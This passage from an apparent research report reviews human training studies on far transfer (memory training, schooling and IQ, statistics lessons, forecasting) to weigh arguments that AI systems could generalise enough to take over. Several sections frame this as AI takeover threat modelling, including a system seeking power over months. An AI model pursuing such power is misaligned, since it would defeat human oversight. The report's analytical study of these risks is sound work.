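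AlphaGo Zero also couldn't do anything except play Go. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess as well, but DeepMind used the same general method to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. These programs are good evidence that machines can surpass the best humans in a field and that one training method can work in several fields, but they are not evidence of far transfer.

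### Culture as the source of the human lead

Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees assumes that humans owe their success mainly to better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has disputed this for much of his career. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that people are clever because communities share information and pass it down the generations, and that innate brainpower matters much less.

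For example, people seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia. Others could then easily learn from it, and people went on to use it in mills, clocks and industrial machines. Similarly, some societies traditionally had no exact number words above three. A child who learns modern arithmetic can solve problems that the cleverest adults in those societies could not have solved.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing people with apes. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), a summary of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes a study in which 106 chimpanzees, 105 two-year-old children and 32 orangutans did 15 tasks. The children's great advantage was in learning from others. According to an article by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, apes do almost as well as toddlers in tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and quantity. According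 to Jason Collins's review of Henrich's book, a trained chimpanzee is often better than an adult human at recalling the order of ten digits flashed briefly on a screen. But Collins hints that humans may have some advantage in raw brainpower.

Toddlers have most of their mental development ahead of them, so it is hard to know how much to conclude from testing them. Testing adults would not settle the matter either, because the effects of a better brain are hard to separate from those of years of culture.

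Experiments on groups of people avoid this problem. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe one in which volunteers learned to tie rock-climbing knots or copy a picture with photo-editing software, then passed on what they knew to the next "generation". In some groups, each learner could study more people from the previous generation than in others. By the last generation, the worst performer in these better-connected groups did better than the best performer in the others. Both kinds of group had talented members, but only the better-connected groups improved on the previous generation's best work. The tasks were fairly easy to copy, though, and copying may matter less for work that depends on judgement.

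Barak and Edelman use history to make the same point. They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer. They estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, with no improvement in the human brain. They suspect that our advantage over chimpanzees in passing on knowledge matters more than the difference in intelligence between individuals of the two species.

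Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet cites a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so his win doesn't show that one mind can beat a crowd without culture.

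Only humans have this kind of culture. Chimpanzees have traditions and sometimes teach each other, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that they have built up to tools of more than three parts. So the ability to pass things on is not enough, and something about human brains, human groups or both must allow knowledge to accumulate.

Culture and individual ability may well have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. When tested in zoos with similar living conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues think that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at learning alone. A comparison of two species can't rule out other causes. But Burkart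 and colleagues (2017) also find much evidence of general-purpose thinking in animals, so general ability doesn't seem to be just a product of human culture.

If Henrich is right, a machine more intelligent than any one person might still be far less capable than human society. Katja Grace raises this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It is a serious problem for anyone who infers from the chimpanzee comparison alone that a slightly superhuman machine would dominate us.

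However, a language model gets much of human culture from its training text. The main thing it lacks is the know-how that people pass on by working together. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research which found that countries cannot innovate in an industry unless they already have certain related ones. The researchers attributed this to the fact that much of the necessary skill comes only from apprenticeship and practice. This supports David Hugh-Jones's worry about tacit skill and suggests that a model trained on text would know more about running a factory than it could put to use.

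Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the cultural account to dispute the argument that AI abilities will take off suddenly because human abilities did. Pope thinks the human takeoff had a special cause. For most of evolution, what an animal learned in its lifetime largely died with it. Once people could pass on much of what they knew, progress became far faster. AI training already keeps what a model has learned, so Pope sees no similar obstacle whose removal would cause a sudden leap. AI systems might still gain from copying and pooling what they learn in ways that people can't.

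### Comparing human and machine training

The second reply to the sceptics, which is independent of the points above, is that the human trials tested only small amounts of narrow practice. A typical trial gives an adult tens of hours of practice at one kind of task. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, so 20 hours of exercises add roughly one part in 9,000 to that person's experience. It would be surprising if so little practice made the person better at everything.

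Pretraining is on a completely different scale. The network starts as random numbers, and everything it can do comes from training. The data runs to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day would need more than 90,000 years to get through a trillion words. The nearest human counterparts to the stages of machine learning are roughly these:

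| Machine learning | Nearest human counterpart | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Childhood, schooling and inherited culture together | A child starts with an evolved brain and can act on the world, while a model starts from random weights and predicts text |
| Post-training | A training course | A model can make far more attempts than a person could |
| In-context learning | Spotting an analogy or using a hint | A model may lose what it learned when the prompt ends, but the prompt can be as long as several books |

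None of these comparisons is exact. A million-token prompt holds about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person around 50 hours to read, so in-context learning at that length is more like taking a short course than having a sudden insight.

The trials are most relevant to post-training on a narrow task. If developers rewarded a model for solving one kind of puzzle and it got no better at anything else, that would be much like the human result. For pretraining, the closest human evidence would be on the effects of years of broad education.

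Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar comparison in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026). He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because people inherit brains that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts almost blank. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. In Patel's earlier interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever finds that pretraining has some similarity to both childhood and evolution but no real human equivalent. This report applies the comparison to trials of human training, which neither Amodei nor Sutskever does.

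Amodei also gives a reason to think that varied training matters. He recalls that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on a fairly narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at predicting this text did little for other tasks. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it could continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician fits a line to data. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers add more kinds of task. GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from variety. But a trial that trains people on one exercise can't test the effect of such variety.

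Sutskever is more doubtful about what pretraining supplies. He says a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids some mistakes that models make. He also describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution gave people a built-in sense of whether things are going well or badly, and he is unsure whether a model can get this from text. Someone trying to gain power over many months would need that kind of judgement.

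The differences between people and models could therefore mean that models transfer less than people do, and Sutskever himself thinks they generalise much worse. Patel, drawing on the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, puts a related objection to Amodei. If models learned as people do, developers would not need to build special training tasks to teach them to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei replies that these tasks are meant to produce general skill, not to cover every skill one by one. But a model that owed its versatility to broad practice might do badly at a task missing from its training, even where a person with far less experience would cope.

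## Human training trials in which far transfer fails

Step 1 of the transfer argument, that human training rarely transfers far, rests on more than a century of experiments. Around 1900, schools claimed that their lessons improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested whether practice at one small task had any such general effect.

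### Guessing areas and marking words

In one experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth trained six people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles by having them look up the right answer after each guess. By the end of training, one of them, T, was wrong by only about 2 square centimetres on average. T then retook a test from before the training, which didn't provide the right answers. T's average error had fallen from 9.0 to 6.0 square centimetres on rectangles of the same shape, and from 15.8 to 11.1 on triangles, circles and irregular figures, so T was still far worse at these than at the training pieces. Two of the six people did worse on the other shapes after training than before.

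Other volunteers practised marking certain kinds of word on a printed page. One of them, W, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. W's time for a set of pages fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors halved from 22 to 11. But W's time for marking other parts of speech barely changed, from about 43 minutes to 41, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

When practice on one task did improve another, Thorndike and Woodworth looked for something the two tasks shared. Five people who had practised finding words containing both *e* and *s* improved most in accuracy on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the trained one. In the area experiment, one person noticed a constant bias in their guesses and learned to correct for it. This helped with every shape, and their error on the unfamiliar ones fell from 28.0 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded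 that practice on one task improves another only where the two have "identical elements", which became the common-elements theory. These elements can be quite abstract, as the correction for bias shows.

These were small experiments, and Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called the word-marking ones "rough". An early form of control group, eight people, took three of the word tests twice with no training in between. They were 5 to 14% faster the second time, so some of the trained group's gains in speed came from repeating the test. All the tests were close to the training. Thorndike and Woodworth did not check whether marking words helped with mental arithmetic, because everyday observation and some preliminary experiments had already persuaded them that it wouldn't. They were surprised by how quickly the benefit faded even between very similar tasks.

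### Chess positions and strings of digits

Later research on experts suggested why skill stays so specific to the practiced task. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master put back about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

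Chase and Simon explained this by "chunking". A master recognises a very large number of common patterns, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembers each as a single item. Masters can hold about as many items in mind as anyone else, but each of their items contains several pieces. A random board has few familiar patterns, so the advantage largely disappears. (Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.) If masters play well because they recognise chess patterns, we shouldn't expect chess to help with mathematics, where the patterns are different.

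Chase and another psychologist, Anders Ericsson, found something similar in a student who practised repeating strings of digits. He began with about seven digits, which is normal, and after more than 200 hours he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. But he could repeat only about six letters. Practice had given him a method for remembering numbers but did not improve the rest of his memory.

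Skill may not fully transfer even within a field. Sala and colleagues cite research in which experts did significantly worse when they worked outside their speciality in the same field. They think the failure of far transfer supports theories based on chunking.

### Training working memory to raise intelligence

The most popular attempt to get around these limits was to train working memory, the ability to briefly hold and use information in mind. People with good working memory tend to reason well, so exercises that enlarged working memory itself, rather than just teaching a trick for one kind of material, might improve reasoning too.

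In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that this had worked. Their volunteers practised a hard version of the n-back exercise, in which they had to keep track of positions on a screen and spoken letters at the same time. After 8 to 19 days of training, they had gained more than untrained people on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and those who trained longer gained more. Gobet and Sala quote the study's conclusion that fluid intelligence can improve "without practicing the testing tasks themselves". But the comparison group had done no training, so the trained group may have gained more because they tried harder or expected to do better.

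Thomas Redick and colleagues tested this in 2013. They gave one group 20 sessions of the same n-back exercise and another group 20 sessions of searching for items on a screen, which also got harder as people improved. A third group had no training. The n-back group became much better at n-back, but its scores on a range of intelligence tests improved no more than the other groups' scores.

In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 87 studies of working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports their effect sizes as about 0.8 on tasks that were the same as the training or very similar, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and below 0.1 on tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Some of the reported near transfer may be exaggerated. *Can we enhance working memory?*, a 2024 review of bias in such studies, cites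 an analysis which found that several earlier studies had counted slightly altered versions of the training exercise as tests of working memory in general.

Children show the same pattern. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) pooled 41 studies with 2,375 children. The more a memory test resembled the training, the more the children improved on it. In studies with active control groups, the effect size for intelligence, mathematics and language was 0.001.

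Longer training does not seem to help much. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, participants did about 40 hours of exercises and became much better at memory tasks, but these gains did not transfer to intelligence.

Sala and colleagues suspect that memory training does not enlarge working memory, even when it raises scores on other memory tests. If it did, they argue, reasoning and schoolwork should also improve, because both depend on working memory. On this view, trainees learn methods that work on similar tests, as the runner learned a method for digits. They assume that better working memory causes better reasoning. If the two are correlated only because both depend on something else, training could enlarge working memory without improving reasoning.

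### Pooling the trials of many kinds of training

The broadest summary of these trials is a 2019 second-order meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues, which pools the results of 14 other meta-analyses. It covers 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. Four of the meta-analyses concern near transfer from memory training. The other ten concern far transfer from memory training, video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks.

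Memory training produced near transfer, improving performance on other memory tests by 0.30 before correction and 0.19 after. The gains were largest in children without learning disabilities. The ten average effects for far transfer ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 before correction and from −0.03 to 0.02 after.

| Training | Trainees | Far transfer, uncorrected | Far transfer, corrected | Samples with active controls |
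|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory | Children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Working memory | Adults | 0.12 | −0.01 | 27 |
| Working memory | Older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Action video games | Adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 25 |
| Other video games | Adults | 0.15 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Video games | Older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | 4 |
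| Music | Children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 18 |
| Chess | Children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exergames | Older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 | 8 |

One of the two changes behind the corrected figures is to use only trials with an active control group. Suppose people who do memory exercises go from an average of 100 to 105 on an IQ test, and people who do nothing go from 100 to 102 because they have seen the test before. The difference is 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, since a standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points. Now suppose another group solves word puzzles, expects to benefit, and also goes from 100 to 105. Compared with this active control group, the memory exercises had no effect. The extra 3 points came from expecting to do well, trying harder or something else the two activities had in common.

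The other change is a correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes but not failures. For example, suppose researchers run ten small trials of a useless exercise. By chance, four trials find benefits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, four find harms of the same sizes, and two find no effect, so the true average is zero. If journals publish only the four that found benefits, the published average is 0.25.

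We can't see unpublished trials, but we can look for signs of them in the published results. Luck affects small trials more than large ones, so publishing only the successes exaggerates the results of small trials the most. A trial with 20 people per group has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.32, while one with 200 per group has a standard error of about 0.10. Suppose the published small trials show an average effect of 0.32 and the large ones 0.10. A straight line through these two points reaches zero effect at a standard error of zero, so the corrected estimate is zero. If small and large trials both averaged 0.2, the line would be flat and the estimate would stay at 0.2. Sala and colleagues used this method for most of their corrections.

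Across all ten kinds of far-transfer evidence, the average uncorrected effect was 0.12, equivalent to about 2 IQ points. Either correction alone reduced it to 0.04, and both together to 0.00.

The exact zero deserves some caution because, when their main test showed no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. They accept that such choices are partly arbitrary, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Across all 134 samples with active controls, the average effect without correcting for publication bias was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even the top of that range is only about one IQ point. The evidence is much stronger for memory training, which has 70 of these samples, than for chess, which has three.

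### Whether the programmes are too different to pool

Many researchers who work on cognitive training reject this way of summarising it. In 2019 C. Shawn Green and 47 colleagues argued that each kind of training is different and will therefore have its own pattern of effects. They thought that even a label such as "working-memory training" might be too broad. They also said that differences in method made studies difficult or impossible to compare directly. If they are right, an average near zero could hide some programmes that work.

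Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test whether the programmes differ and should not assume that they do, because results vary by chance even when nothing else does. They borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but with an average of 40 people per study, the observed correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were statistically significant. The link also appeared stronger in large organisations than in small ones, a difference readers could easily find reasons for, even though organisation size was a random label.

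In a training trial with 20 people per group and a true effect of zero, there is about a one in 20 chance that luck will produce an effect size above 0.6 or below −0.6. To tell whether programmes really differ, we have to compare the variation in their results with the variation luck would cause. The ten uncorrected averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.036, while Sala and colleagues' figures imply that sampling error alone would give about 0.048. The programmes therefore differ slightly less than we would expect if they all had exactly the same effect.

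This is good evidence against the claim that the programmes have very different effects. It can't rule out differences of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and it isn't evidence about programmes that nobody has tried. Sala and colleagues say that, strictly, their findings apply only to the populations and programmes they examined.

A few laboratories do report much larger effects. A group in Padua ran more than ten studies of memory training for older adults and found medium to large gains, including far transfer, in nearly all of them. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, an undemanding task. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found small near transfer and no far transfer. Green and his colleague Daphne Bavelier found unusually large benefits from action video games. Gobet and Sala attribute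 these to reporting problems in the studies, some of which Green and Bavelier have since corrected.

Researchers also dispute whether the type of control group matters. In 2020 Jacky Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi, found no meaningful difference between trials with active and passive controls, which would undermine one of the two corrections. Gobet and Sala object that the analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer, although only far transfer shows much of a placebo effect in Gobet and Sala's own data. They estimate that effect at 0.15 to 0.20 at most in memory training and found none in video-game training.

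The control group can also be too strong. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, re-examined a later analysis by Sala and Gobet, which had found no effect of music lessons on children's thinking or schoolwork in trials with active controls. In some of those trials, the control group had practised the skill being tested. For example, some control children were trained in the sounds of language and then tested on them. Music lessons therefore had to achieve as much through far transfer as direct practice did through near transfer. After removing 21 such comparisons, Bigand and Tillmann found an effect of about 0.23 for music. Their criticism is fair, and it makes the evidence on music less settled than the evidence on memory exercises. But their remaining data still included many trials with passive control groups.

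Some researchers argue that training works for certain people and that the average hides this. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must harm others, which is hard to believe of a memory exercise. A 2025 German trial, *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging*, is more favourable to the idea. Of 180 older adults who trained in logical reasoning for four weeks, 74 met a preset standard for improvement on an untrained test of fluid intelligence. Only 19 still met it three months later. Some people will pass any such threshold by luck, so the comparison with the control group matters most. The trained group gained more, but the researchers describe its gains only as "numerically greater". Reasoning exercises are also fairly similar to a test of fluid intelligence.

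### Meta-analyses since 2024

Recent work adds detail but does not overturn the main result. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, another second-order meta-analysis, found small gains in working memory from several kinds of training. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* concludes that general perceptual and cognitive exercises do not improve performance in sport.

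Transfer between two kinds of memory exercise may be stronger in one direction than in the other. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies of these exercises. In "span" tasks, people recall a list, sometimes while doing something else. In "updating" tasks, such as n-back, they must keep replacing old items with new ones. Updating practice improved span performance by 0.18, while span practice improved updating by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two directions was uncertain in the full data but much clearer among people under 18, at 0.36 for updating practice and −0.06 for span practice.

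The common-elements theory does not predict this asymmetry by itself, since two tasks share the same elements whichever one a person practises. Fu and colleagues suggest that a demanding task exercises everything an easier task needs, but not the other way round. If so, transfer would depend on which task people train on as well as how similar the tasks are.

Fu and colleagues also looked at outcomes other than memory, including intelligence, mathematics and speed. Updating practice had an effect of 0.12 and span practice 0.01, though this difference too could be due to chance. They take this as a sign that demanding exercises transfer more widely. However, 0.12 is the same as Sala and colleagues' average before correction. Fu and colleagues did not give a separate figure for trials with active controls, so their effect could shrink in the same way.

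Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, studied people who might have more to gain from training because they have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. Across eight trials the far-transfer effect was 0.23, but the confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 0.81. Without one unusual trial the effect was 0.00, and at least 12 weeks after training it was 0.02. Eight trials are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

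Individual trials still report successes. In a 2026 trial, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults practised updating their memory, switching between tasks and suppressing distractions. They then did better than an active control group at remembering to carry out plans in a simulated week, such as buying pens while at the shops. The researchers classify this as far transfer, but they also explain that remembering a plan uses all three trained skills. Thorndike and Woodworth would therefore probably have expected some improvement.

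### What the trials leave untested

Most of the trials are too small to be informative on their own. The typical group has about 20 people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is as large as 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is more than anyone should expect from a few weeks of exercises. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Pooling the trials largely solves this problem for memory training, but not for chess, where there are too few good trials to pool.

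The trials are also short. In Fu and colleagues' data, half the training programmes lasted seven hours or less, and people who trained for more than five hours showed no sign of gaining more than those who trained for less. The two-year trial suggests that 40 hours is not enough either. So a slightly longer course would probably make little difference, though years of schooling might.

Thorndike and Woodworth also noted that they had measured how well people did at a new task, not how quickly they could then improve at it. Practice at one task might not improve a person's first attempt at another but still help them learn it faster. The trials that Sala and colleagues pooled also compared scores immediately after training ended, so they give little evidence on whether training can improve the ability to learn.

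Finally, everyone in these trials, including the children, could speak, reason and remember before the first session. The trials are good evidence for step 1 of the transfer argument, because a few hours of one activity added little or nothing to these general abilities. They do not show how people first acquire such abilities.

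## Human learning that does carry over to distant tasks

If any training improves people's thinking in general, it is probably school, because school lasts for years and covers many subjects. An adult who does 20 hours of memory exercises has usually already spent about 10,000 hours at school. There is good evidence that school raises IQ scores. Researchers have also found that people can learn a general rule of reasoning and apply it to problems very different from those in the lesson.

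### Schooling and IQ

People with more schooling score higher on IQ tests, but this could be because clever children stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) pooled 42 data sets on 615,812 people, from studies that tried to account for this in one of three ways.

Some of the studies use changes in the law. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with some areas changing earlier than others. Once an area changed, boys there had to stay on whether they were clever or not, and the army tested their intelligence when they were about 19. Suppose such a reform makes a quarter of boys stay for two more years, so that average schooling rises by half a year, and average IQ rises by one point. If the reform affected IQ only by keeping boys at school, each extra year raised IQ by two points. The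 Norwegian estimate was 3.7 points per extra year.

Other studies use the birthday rules for starting school. A child born just before the cut-off date can start a year earlier than a child born just after it, although they are almost the same age. Researchers measure how much scores rise with age among children in the same school year, and look for a jump at the cut-off. Suppose scores rise by a quarter point per month of age, but the youngest children in one school year score five points higher than the oldest in the year below. Age explains very little of that difference, so most of it must come from the extra year of school. In a study of over 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

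The remaining studies compare people who had the same score in childhood but went on to different amounts of education.

| Comparison | Gain per extra year of education | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same childhood score | 1.2 IQ points | The childhood test measures ability imperfectly |
| People before and after a change in the law | 2.1 IQ points | The result applies to pupils who would otherwise have left early |
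| Children on either side of a birthday cut-off | 5.2 IQ points | Many of the tests cover what the school has just taught |

The first figure may be too high. If two people get the same score at 11 and only one goes to university, the one who goes was probably a little cleverer than the score suggested, and so would do better on a later test even if university taught them nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this kind of objection and questions whether higher education has even a small effect. It accepts that the evidence on basic schooling is stronger, because the law and the calendar create natural experiments.

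The 5.2-point figure may also be misleading, because nearly half of the tests in the birthday studies covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

The changes in the law are probably the best guide. Their effect showed no sign of fading, even among people tested at around 70. Correcting for publication bias reduces the estimate from 2.1 IQ points per year of education to 1.4. A genetic study, *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, estimated 0.16 standard deviations per year, or 2.4 points, which is similar to the uncorrected figure. It compared people whose genes made them more or less likely to stay in education, which works only if those genes do not affect intelligence in other ways.

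Some of this is far transfer. Changes in the law raised scores by 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed that need no outside knowledge. But the gain is small for the time it takes. A school year is roughly 1,000 hours, so if a year's gain of two IQ points accumulated evenly, 20 hours would add 0.04 points, or about 0.003 standard deviations. No trial of the usual size could detect that, so the failure of short cognitive training doesn't conflict with the evidence on school.

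We also can't multiply two points by twelve years to get the effect of a whole education, because later years may add less than earlier ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether they do. A year of school also takes the place of a year spent some other way, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school may demand more memory and reasoning than the usual alternatives, such as a job or unemployment.

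### Many skills or one general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern general mental ability, or *g*. School could raise IQ scores by improving either *g* or several separate skills.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to tell these apart using data on 1,091 people in Scotland. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten tests at about 70. If school had raised *g*, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, with the largest advantage on the tests most closely tied to *g*. But a model in which schooling improved separate skills fitted the data better. More schooling was associated with higher scores on seven tests, most strongly on remembering a story. It had no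 clear association with scores on the other three, which involved holding items briefly in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that the benefits of school do not transfer far enough to raise general ability.

The evidence for this is not very strong. All the models fitted the data well, and the best fitted only modestly better than the rest. Most participants had similar amounts of schooling (an average of 10.7 years, with a standard deviation of 1.1). They also took the later tests more than 50 years after leaving school, by which time an early gain in general ability could have faded.

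Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't rule out far transfer, because learning can spread to several distant tasks without spreading to all of them. The seven tests included completing visual patterns and copying designs with coloured blocks, which schools rarely teach. Some psychologists think *g* is a single underlying capacity, while others think it arises because skills help each other develop, as when reading builds the vocabulary people use in reasoning. On the second view, improving many skills is much the same as improving general ability.

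### Teaching a rule that applies everywhere

Some lessons learned in school are useful in many subjects. One is the law of large numbers, by which a large random sample is a better guide to the whole than a small one. It applies to opinion polls, but also to a student who dislikes a college after a one-day visit even though several friends have been happy there for years.

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught this rule to adults and high school students in about 25 minutes. The trainees read an explanation, watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples. They then answered 15 questions on everyday matters. Trained people used statistical ideas in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for untrained people, and used them correctly more often.

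The worked examples all came from areas such as sport and schoolwork, where people can measure results objectively. But the training helped just as much with problems about slot machines and matters of taste, such as choosing a college. In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples, and again the trainees did no better on the kind of problem they had studied than on other kinds. By contrast, the skill Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers had at judging rectangles helped them much less with triangles.

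These tests came immediately after the lesson, and the instructions told trained people that the law of large numbers might help. Another experiment removed the prompt. An interviewer telephoned 193 men from a university statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and claimed to be doing a survey about sport. One question was why the baseball player who wins Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next year. A good answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck. Of the students interviewed at the start of the course, 16% mentioned chance, compared with 37% at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, the share rose from 50% to 70%, but on two other questions the course made no difference. The experiment had no comparison group of students who were not taking statistics, so the course may not have caused all of the improvement.

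Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested postgraduate students at the University of Michigan when they started and again at the beginning of their third year. Psychology and medical students became much better at spotting small samples and missing control groups, including in everyday problems, but law and chemistry students did not. Psychology, medical and law students all improved at checking "if–then" rules, such as whether every passenger entering a country has had a cholera vaccination, while chemistry students did not.

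The pattern matches what each course teaches. Psychologists and doctors have to deal with chance and with causes that are hard to separate, lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, and chemists can mostly avoid both. Age and practice at taking tests therefore don't easily explain the gains. Lehman and colleagues repeated part of the study at another university, where the scores of students in the social branches of psychology rose from 41% to 64% on the statistical questions while chemists' scores barely changed. The groups were small, though, and students had chosen their own subjects, so the psychologists may have been unusually ready to learn this kind of reasoning.

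Lehman and colleagues argue that psychologists after Thorndike were too quick to generalise from a few unhelpful rules, such as those for estimating areas. People already partly understand that small samples are unreliable, so a lesson can build on that. The common-elements theory can accommodate this result if an abstract rule counts as an element that two problems share.

### Forecasting world events

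Chang, Chen and colleagues later pointed out that studies of statistics courses lack random assignment. A forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, provided a better test. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in probability, as they report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Over two years, forecasters gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

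The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is:

(probability given to "yes" − result for "yes")² + (probability given to "no" − result for "no")²

The result counts as 1 for the answer that turned out to be right and 0 for the other, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

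Training made a small but useful difference. In the first year, among people who worked alone, forecasts made midway through the period a question was open scored 0.40 without training and 0.36 with it, where lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the right answer a 58% chance instead of 55%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the tournament and reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each year. Later versions of the course also covered political leaders and institutions, so the improvement may not all come from the rules about probability.

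Extra effort could explain part of the gain, because the comparison group took no course. But the benefit remained when Mellers and colleagues accounted for how early and how often people made forecasts. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* poses a more serious challenge. It estimated each forecaster's underlying ability from the same two years of data and, after controlling for other variables, disputed the original interpretation of the results. The volunteers were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to a later paper on the tournament, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015), so the same course might do less for other people.

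Practice without general rules may not be enough. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave people repeated feedback on their confidence. The feedback did not improve their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they gave matched how often they were right.

Strategic power depends partly on forecasting skill, so this result is more relevant to AI takeover than a gain on a pattern puzzle would be. But it is only partly far transfer. The questions covered many countries and subjects, but the task was always the one the course had taught, estimating the probability of an event.

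### The fortress and the tumour

People often fail to use what they know because it does not occur to them. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in experiments published in 1980 and 1983. They asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour deep in a patient's body. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would not harm the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

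Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a whole army would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends them along different roads so that they arrive at the same time.

| What students had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | About 10% |
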